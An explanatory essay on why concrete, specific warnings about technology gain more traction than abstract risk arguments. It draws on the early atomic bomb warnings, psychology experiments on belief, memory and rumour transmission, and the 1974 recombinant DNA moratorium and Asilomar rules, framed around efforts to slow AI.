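# Why concrete warnings about technology spread more easily than abstract ones, and what this means for slowing AI

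## What abstract risk models and concrete warnings are

An abstract risk model is a causal argument about how a technology could do harm, based on theory rather than on a case that has occurred. A concrete warning ties the danger to a particular event, victim, place, mechanism or quantity. The gravest warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly abstract. Some researchers argue that AI systems could act against human intentions when nobody is able to correct or stop them, which they call loss of control, and the worst outcomes they describe include human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so listeners can judge the warning only by its reasoning. People who want governments to delay or limit AI on these grounds compete for officials' time with people who can point to a train crash or a poisoned river.

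Transfer, the spread of a risk model to a new audience, has four stages. The audience must notice the argument (attention), think it likely enough to matter (belief), rank it above other claims on the same time and money (priority), and act on it (action). A warning can stall at any stage. For example, a minister may read a paper on asteroid impacts, find no fault in it, and still spend the year's money on flood defences. The warning got her attention and perhaps her belief, but stalled at priority.

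A warning can be concrete in two ways, which often occur together but don't have to. It is vivid if it presents an event or a victim that the listener can picture, and specific if it contains a quantity, mechanism or place that somebody could check. A photograph of a child burned by a faulty heater is vivid, but it doesn't show how many heaters are faulty. An engineer's estimate that one heater in 4,000 will leak at a particular valve is specific, but most people would soon forget it.

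The early history of the atomic bomb helps to distinguish abstract risk models from concrete warnings. Between 1939 and 1941, before any atomic bomb had hurt anyone, scientists presented a similar risk model to governments several times, adding more numbers each time.

### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1941

In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron strikes it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard the news in January and reasoned that if the splitting nucleus also released neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a bomb. Szilard recalls in the UC San Diego Library's *America 1938 through November 1940* that Enrico Fermi, already a Nobel laureate, called this possibility remote. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him for a figure, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that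 ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. He expected funding to follow, but it did not. Fermi gave the US Navy a cautious account of the work, and nothing came of it. That October the research director of Union Carbon and Carbide asked Szilard what the practical applications would be. Szilard could not yet say, and the company declined to lend him the graphite he needed.

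By then he had also drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain in the near future, and powerful bombs as "conceivable—though much less certain". Its one example was a bomb carried by boat that destroys a whole port, and it added that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. It gave no figures for the bomb's weight, force, cost or building time. Its requests were also modest: someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and help finding money for university laboratories.

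Roosevelt, preoccupied with the war in Europe, took more than two months to hear the case, but was convinced within a day that the subject deserved study, according to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. Even so, the work got very little priority. The committee he appointed met on 21 October. As Szilard remembered it, the Army's representative told the physicists that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, which came through in February 1940. At a second meeting in April, the members were willing to go on only "a step or two at a time", according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Szilard noted with disbelief that nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939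 to the spring of 1940.

In the autumn of 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, published a theory of critical mass, the smallest quantity of material that can sustain an explosive reaction. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into his formulae because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist in Britain, asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and this time they worked out the numbers.

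A sphere of uranium-235 explodes if fission creates more neutrons than escape through the surface. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) assumed 2.3 neutrons per fission, a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, and a fission cross-section (the target area that a nucleus offers to a passing neutron) of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On those values, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus. The critical radius is 0.8 of that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams. They suggested about one kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb, and calculated that five kilograms would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They also estimated that a factory would need about 100,000 separating tubes to produce 100 grams a day.

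Frisch and Peierls wrote a second, plainer paper for readers who didn't know physics. In it they gave the critical size as about one pound and the explosion as equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, with a blast that would probably cover the centre of a big city. They acknowledged that the critical size rested on theoretical ideas nobody had confirmed, and said that a small separated sample of uranium-235 would be enough to determine it.

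Frisch and Peierls were right to worry about their estimate of the critical mass. It was "far too low", according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), although their analysis was fundamentally sound. Errors grow quickly in this calculation because mass rises with the cube of the radius. If neutrons travel twice as far as assumed, the critical mass is eight times as large. Sixteen months after the memorandum, British physicists were using an estimate of about ten kilograms. The memorandum's most striking figure was too low by more than a factor of ten, but it was still useful because other physicists could see which measurement would confirm or correct it.

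The memorandum went to a new British committee, soon code-named MAUD, which first met in April 1940. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 they were recommending a bomb project of the highest priority, while admitting that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. They explained what their calculated yield would do by comparing it to a known disaster, the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within about three-quarters of a mile.

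| | Einstein, August 1939 | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | "a large mass of uranium" | critical size about one pound of uranium-235 | about 25 lb of uranium-235 |
| Force | could destroy a port and some land around it | about 1,000 tons of dynamite | about 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Delivery | by boat, perhaps too heavy for aircraft | not discussed in detail | by bomber, with a parachute |
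| Time | no estimate | several months at best to separate the uranium | material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| Cost | no estimate | "certainly not prohibitive" | about £5 million for the plant |

In August 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, put the case for the bomb to him, and Churchill authorised a full-scale effort, according to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*. In Washington, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the British findings and reached similar conclusions that November. Its members were less hopeful about the bomb's effectiveness, timing and cost, according to *The British Mission*, but their report led Roosevelt to order an all-out programme.

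The numbers were only part of the reason, since Germany had conquered France in the meantime and the physics had improved. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence in America partly to its specific plans and partly to its authors, whom Roosevelt and his science advisers trusted. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. They learned how far the British had got only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over in August 1941 and told them to work only on the bomb, which he said would cost $25 million. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* treats his visit as the catalyst. The episode shows that a warning can pass through all four stages without a victim, since in this case specific estimates from people whom officials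 trusted were enough.

The action that followed was to build the weapon. Szilard had first sought a kind of restraint, trying to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to keep the neutron results secret from Germany, but the plan collapsed when Frédéric Joliot published his in Paris. Frisch and Peierls observed that the bomb would kill many civilians and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They still urged Britain to produce it as a counter-threat in case Germany had one, and Cherwell argued to Churchill that letting the Germans build it first would be unforgivable. Anyone who shows convincingly how powerful a technology will be also gives the listener a reason to want it.

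It is debatable how far this applies to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, rivals' work on it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. She argues that the history still provides useful cautionary cases. The reasoning that led from "this is possible" to "we must have it first" depended much more on having a rival than on anything specific to uranium.

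### Why discounting an abstract claim can be reasonable

The officials who offered Szilard $6,000 misjudged uranium, but their caution was reasonable given what they knew. A bomb required that fission release neutrons, that there be enough of them, that some arrangement of material sustain the reaction, that it run fast enough to explode, and that the device be light enough to deliver. Suppose a listener gives each of these five steps a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the listener should think the conclusion more likely false than true even though every step seems plausible. At 0.9 per step the chance is 0.59, and at 0.7 it is 0.17, so careful people can disagree widely about the danger because of small differences in their estimates for each step.

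This argument is incomplete because multiplying along one chain gives the probability of harm by only one route. The route to an atomic bomb that Einstein described used a large mass of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls explained in their technical paper that a reaction dependent on slow neutrons would release little more energy than ordinary explosives, so a sceptic would have been right to doubt that bomb. But they then found another route, using pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. If a harm can come about by three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.33, the chance of at least one is about 0.70.

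Abstract claims are also hard for outsiders to check. Roosevelt could not evaluate a neutron cross-section, and the people who could were sometimes wrong. For a while in 1939, Fermi and Szilard believed they had shown that a chain reaction would run in a mixture of uranium and water, but George Placzek pointed out their error. Officials hear many warnings, many of which come to nothing, and a government that acted on all of them would soon have no money left for the real threats. Less justifiably, listeners may also discount a warning because no example comes easily to mind or because they suspect the messenger's motives.

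Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a warning should count. All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 new technologies, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are seriously dangerous. Experts issue a warning about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 90 true warnings and 1,980 false ones, so a technology that has attracted a warning is dangerous with probability

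90 / (90 + 1,980) ≈ 4%.

Now suppose that a visible incident, such as an accident with injuries, occurs with 50 per cent of the dangerous technologies and 2 per cent of the safe ones. There are 50 incidents of the first sort and 198 of the second, and the probability of danger after an incident is

50 / (50 + 198) ≈ 20%.

The incident is much stronger evidence because incidents are rare among safe technologies, even though half of the dangerous technologies never produce one. The experts in the example warn about almost every dangerous technology, but their warnings are weak evidence because they also warn about many safe ones. If they warned about only 2 per cent of the safe technologies, a warning would raise the probability of danger to about 31 per cent, above the figure for an incident. This gives specific warnings a legitimate advantage over vague ones. Anyone can say that a new technology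 might be catastrophic, but it is harder to produce a mass, a mechanism and a decisive test for a danger that does not exist, since other experts can find the mistake.

The same invented numbers also give two reasons not to ignore an abstract claim, even when it is reasonable to discount its probability. First, if no incident has occurred, the probability of danger falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so a clean record is weak reassurance. Second, 4 per cent may be high enough to justify acting. On a simple expected-loss calculation, a precaution that would avert the harm is worth taking whenever it costs less than 4 per cent of the loss, which was Rabi's point about dying.

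### Salience and focusing events

People can believe a warning without treating it as a priority. Political scientists study how issues become priorities under the name of agenda-setting. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name unprompted. A poll asking whether AI is dangerous doesn't measure salience, because respondents can agree that it is and never think of it again. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that officials take up a problem after a change in an indicator, feedback on an existing programme, or a crisis or disaster. He called such a crisis a focusing event, and thought that it rarely suffices without a workable policy ready and a favourable political mood. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect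 a definable place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He preferred to call them "potential" focusing events, since many disasters pass without any change in policy. The bomb project needed neither salience nor a focusing event, because a handful of people could order it in secret, and Churchill did not tell even his War Cabinet. A government that wants to restrain a profitable industry in peacetime usually has to do it in public, through legislators who answer to voters.

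## Experiments on how warnings are believed, remembered and passed on

Voters and legislators usually hear a warning second-hand, in a news report or a conversation, and may have to act on it weeks later. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge claims, how much they remember, and what they pass on to others. Most of their experiments use product reviews, trivia or gambles rather than dangerous technologies, and some famous results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

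### Belief

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. They then judged whether the list contained more men or more women. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

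Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easy to remember. It fails when fame or news coverage makes rare things memorable too. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which in fact killed about 16 times as many. If a technology has never caused a catastrophe, people have no example to recall, so its danger will seem remote even if the argument for that danger is good.

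A detailed scenario can stand in for the missing example. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe questioning 115 professional forecasters at a conference in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, using geometric means so that a few very high guesses could not dominate. The result was similar when 245 students estimated the chance of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2 per cent for such a flood anywhere in North America, but 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake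 in California.

The two averages in each pair cannot both be right. Call the suspension A and the invasion B. If A happens, it happens either with B or without it, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Suppose we could list 1,000 equally likely versions of 1983, and five of them contained both an invasion and a suspension. At least five versions would then contain a suspension, and any with a suspension but no invasion would add to that total. Psychologists call the mistake of rating a combination as more probable than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy.

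Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. The invasion probably reminded the second group of a real way the break could happen, which the first group hadn't thought of. If so, part of the error was that the first group's estimate was too low. The format of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the combination. Only 25 per cent did so when the question asked for a number of men out of 100.

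Someone warning about a new danger can make a general claim or tell a specific story of how the disaster would unfold. The general claim is more likely to be true, because each detail in the story could turn out to be wrong, but people may find the story easier to believe.

People also learn about risks from experience, which can lead them to choose differently than if they had read about them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues gave 100 students the same gambles in two forms. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see the outcomes of each before making one choice that counted. One gamble offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds,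 64 per cent took the certain loss, much as people buy insurance, compared with 28 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons.

Much of this gap comes from small samples. Students typically pressed about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. With seven presses, about 48 per cent of them (0.9⁷) would never have seen an outcome with a 10 per cent chance, and so would have had no sign that a large loss was possible. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled many later experiments and found the gap again, although its size depended on the gamble.

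Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied the finding to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Climate scientists know about warming from records and models, while most other people know the climate from their local weather, which had changed slowly. She argued that this experience gives people little reason to feel alarmed, and that without alarm they rarely act. People who have just lived through a rare disaster, however, tend to overreact for a time. Her article interprets laboratory findings and studies of farmers, and did not test climate messages. She also warned against simply frightening people, because greater worry about one hazard seems to reduce worry about others, and people often take a single protective step and then stop.

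A useful technology with a small chance of disaster resembles the button that occasionally loses 32 points, in that people use it every day and are satisfied. Hertwig's result is somewhat encouraging for abstract warnings, because students who only read the probability of the rare loss took it more seriously than those who had tried the button. But those who read it had no reason to doubt the probability, since the experimenters had set it themselves. Nobody can be that sure of the probability that a new technology will cause a catastrophe.

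### Memory

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how much of a claim's effect remains after a day. They asked participants how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each of three hypothetical products would be positive. More accurate answers gave participants a higher chance of winning $30. Any share of positive reviews was equally likely beforehand, so the best guess without further information was 50 per cent.

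Each participant then received a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another product, they received a story, which gave the verdict of a single review and described the experience behind it in six or seven sentences. One story was about a man called Justin, whose sushi fell apart on the plate and whose waiter was rude. They learned nothing more about the remaining product. Participants guessed immediately and again the next day. They received no new information in between, so any change in the average guess had to come from memory.

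| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift in belief a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

These results come from 984 people, and the shifts are measured in percentage points away from 50. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports the same rates of loss. The statistic was slightly more persuasive than the story at first, but by the next day it had less than half the story's effect. Only 7 per cent of participants could repeat the statistic exactly.

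Graeber and colleagues explain the difference by interference, in which similar memories get in each other's way. Fractions about different products look alike, while the story of Justin's dinner is distinctive. Several further experiments support this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six, and stories faded faster when they resembled each other. When participants had to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, the statistic influenced them no more at first, but its effect lasted longer. There was almost no difference between stories and statistics among participants who correctly remembered which type of information they had received, so the main problem was that people forgot the statistic altogether, not that they remembered it inaccurately.

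Even when the story's details were emotionally neutral, 49 per cent of people recalled its type and verdict correctly, well above the rate for statistics. This suggests that a warning can be memorable without being frightening, as long as its details distinguish it from other warnings.

The exact percentages may not hold in politics, because the products were invented and the delay was only one day. Officials hear many more than six warnings, which should make interference worse, but they also keep files. Frisch and Peierls's estimates for the atomic bomb went to a committee whose job was to check them, so their influence didn't depend on a minister's memory. Voters and busy legislators have fewer such safeguards against forgetting.

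Stories also keep influencing people's judgments after they learn that the stories are irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of several hypothetical companies. Some verdicts came alone, and others came with a short story that pointed the same way. Participants then learned that some of this information was about a different company, so it should not have affected their estimates. A verdict alone still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and a verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. This difference disappeared when the researchers used neutral stories. About a third of the original difference came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

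Four points is a small shift, but participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict alone. Some of the stories were favourable, so the finding applies to reassurance as well as alarm. An engaging story that wrongly presents a product as safe could be as hard to correct as a false scare.

### Transmission

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied what happens when people pass a warning on. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on, in chains of up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one down the chains.

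Most of the content was lost as people retold it. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen remained after the first retelling and only three at the end, all of them distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which remained at the end. After the first few conversations, any given piece had about a 20 per cent chance of being lost at each step, so its chance of lasting eight more steps was 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. People at the ends of different chains would have heard quite different accounts, since on average 87 per cent of the content of one chain was missing from another.

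The alarm lasted better than the facts. Favourable statements about triclosan disappeared faster than unfavourable ones, so the share of negative statements rose. People who thought triclosan was risky tended to pass on more of the bad news and less of the good, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard, which Moussaïd and colleagues describe with a simple equation:

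new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of the message − old concern).

Here concern runs from 0 to 1, and s measures how far people adjust. In the experiment, s was about 0.45. If someone with a concern of 0.4 hears a message in which 80 per cent of the opinionated statements are negative, her concern rises to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.58. She is then likely to give a more worried account to the next person.

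In computer simulations with this equation, a neutral message becomes more alarming as it passes through a group of worried people, and more reassuring as it passes through a group of unworried ones. The upward drift in the experiment was therefore partly due to the participants' initial views. If most people think a technology is safe, the same process could make a balanced warning sound less serious each time someone repeats it.

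Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily different kinds of information were lost or changed. They didn't directly compare vivid details with abstract arguments, but their results don't support the idea that concrete facts pass intact from person to person. A number that helps an expert check a claim may be lost after two or three conversations.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) used written messages to compare nuclear energy with food additives, a less frightening topic. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half on each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles that contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements between them. On average, 74 per cent of the statements in the nuclear messages were negative, compared with 65 per cent for additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along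 the additive chains. However, the difference between those trends was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that bad news builds up faster for the more frightening topic.

Jagiello and Hills also tried to correct the drift. They split each chain at the sixth person, who read only the fifth person's message in one branch and also read the four original articles in the other. Reading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent. But in the nuclear chains, people who read the articles still wrote significantly more negative messages than those at the start, so supplying the facts again did not restore the original balance. Their messages were also not significantly less negative than those of people who had not read the articles, though this comparison involved only seven chains and could have missed a modest effect. People who already knew more about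 the topic changed their minds less in response to negative messages, which suggests that background knowledge helps more when people have it before they encounter the alarming version.

In other experiments, reassurance spread better than warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* let players send each other "safe" or "danger" signals when a disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a version with repeated rounds, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round before a disaster, but fewer in later rounds. Players seem to have needed experience of the game before they passed warnings on widely. Stress doesn't necessarily increase alarm. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues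 (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, gave the triclosan task to 146 people and found that concern rose less among those they had put under stress beforehand.

The people in the chains had to say something about the hazard, while the players in the network games could choose whether to raise the alarm. Once people are talking about a risk, bad news may take up more of the conversation, but they may still be reluctant to start it.

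### Replications

Some of the best-known evidence for concrete messages comes from *Truth from Language and Truth from Fit* (2010), in which Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people were more likely to believe trivia statements with concrete wording. Emma Henderson, Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau and Daniel Simons repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019) and found little evidence of a difference. Making a warning's wording more concrete without changing its content is therefore unlikely to make it much more credible.

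The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate some of the $5 they had just earned. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

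*The Identifiable Victim Effect*, by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016), pooled earlier experiments and found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman ran a version of the Rokia study with about 1,000 participants and found no effect. They suggest that people are insensitive to the number of victims, rather than especially generous to a single one. Their result isn't conclusive, because their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas those in the original study gave up real money. Even so, a named victim is a less dependable way to win support than the original figures imply.

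Construal level theory offers a broader explanation of why remote dangers fail to move people. It holds that people think more abstractly about events at a greater psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. In a 1998 study by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, 32 people chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday activities, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. People who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

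*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether psychological distance makes people think more abstractly, with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time increased abstraction by only 0.08 standard deviations, or about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. The effects of distance in place (0.04) and of likelihood (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the direction opposite to the prediction, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering and participants chose them for people like themselves. The effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for this.

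The participants noticed the distances. Others from the same sample, whom Calderon and colleagues asked to rate the scenarios, saw large differences between near and far. But participants didn't think about the far scenarios in noticeably more abstract terms. The experiment was limited because its participants were mostly young and it relied on one questionnaire. It also didn't measure whether people care less about distant dangers, which could be true for other reasons. The result weakens a popular explanation that bringing a risk closer works by making people think about it more concretely.

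### Personalised stories about policy risks

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether people who feel closer to a risk also change their views on policy. Their system uses a language model to help people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening based on the answers. Whenever they pause, it offers short continuations that they can accept or ignore. Each person spends six or seven minutes writing.

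The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life, including payments and navigation. In both experiments, one comparison group read a ready-made story about the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personalised stories relative to each comparison group, in standard deviations.

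| | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that many people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes to it. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the personalised stories shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made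 story, while among the others the effect was close to zero.

The results may also differ because the researchers changed their questions between the experiments. For science funding they asked only two questions about attitudes, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. For satellites they asked seven, about importance, spending and willingness to vote against cuts. The satellite questions may have been better at detecting a change. Nobody has varied how settled people's opinions are while keeping the issue and the questions the same.

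Participants' comments suggest that the 14-month wait helped some of them picture the consequences of the cuts, but others found it unbelievable and so doubted the whole scenario. Some also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid little attention to the policy that was supposed to have caused it. Writers who make a danger personal still need to explain what a government could do about it.

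Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for people's views immediately after the writing task, so they don't know how much of the effect on satellite policy would have lasted until the next day, or whether anyone who said they would vote against cuts would do so.

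## Recombinant DNA: a pause before any harm

Most people who hear a warning about a technology cannot check it. The molecular biologists who read a warning about recombinant DNA in 1974 could judge it as well as anyone, because it concerned experiments they were doing or planning. They postponed some of those experiments although nobody had fallen ill. Seven months later they agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to go ahead.

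### The technique and the feared harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Bernard Talbot describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Besides their main chromosome, bacteria can carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. An enzyme cuts these loops open and cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When a researcher mixes the two in a test tube, some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The added DNA is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own. The technique gave biologists many copies of single genes to study, and later allowed bacteria to produce proteins such as insulin.

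The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Biologists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory, survive, and pass its new genes to other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Genes for antibiotic resistance could make infections harder to treat, and genes from a tumour virus might cause cancer, though nobody had seen any of this happen.

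### The moratorium

In June 1973, biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire heard several reports showing that they could now join DNA from very different sources. A majority voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were concerned. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary", but didn't propose stopping any experiment.

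The Academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, went further. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment until the hazards had been better assessed or ways had been found to contain them. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For other animal DNA, they advised caution but not a halt. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, to form an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

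The letter's eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose own experiments it cited as examples of what the technique could do. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep atomic results secret. Many biologists protested against the 1974 moratorium, but they "universally observed" it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium had no inspectors, so this claim depends on nobody having noticed a violation.

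### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 155 people took part: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Groups of specialists had written proposals beforehand. The organisers turned these into a draft statement by the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. They disagreed about how large the risks were, but nearly all accepted that every experiment needed adequate containment. An overwhelming majority thought most of the research could proceed on that condition.

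*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Nobody could measure the risk, so the participants estimated it by asking whether the two organisms already exchanged genes in nature, whether either caused disease, and whether the DNA might contain a hidden virus. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, needed more containment than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it was more likely to include a virus that could infect people.

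| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, in the safest host available | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates or animal viruses | Weakened host bacteria, gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out |
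| High | Experiments that might produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |
| Too high for existing facilities | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, cultures of over 10 litres that could make harmful products | Defer the experiment |

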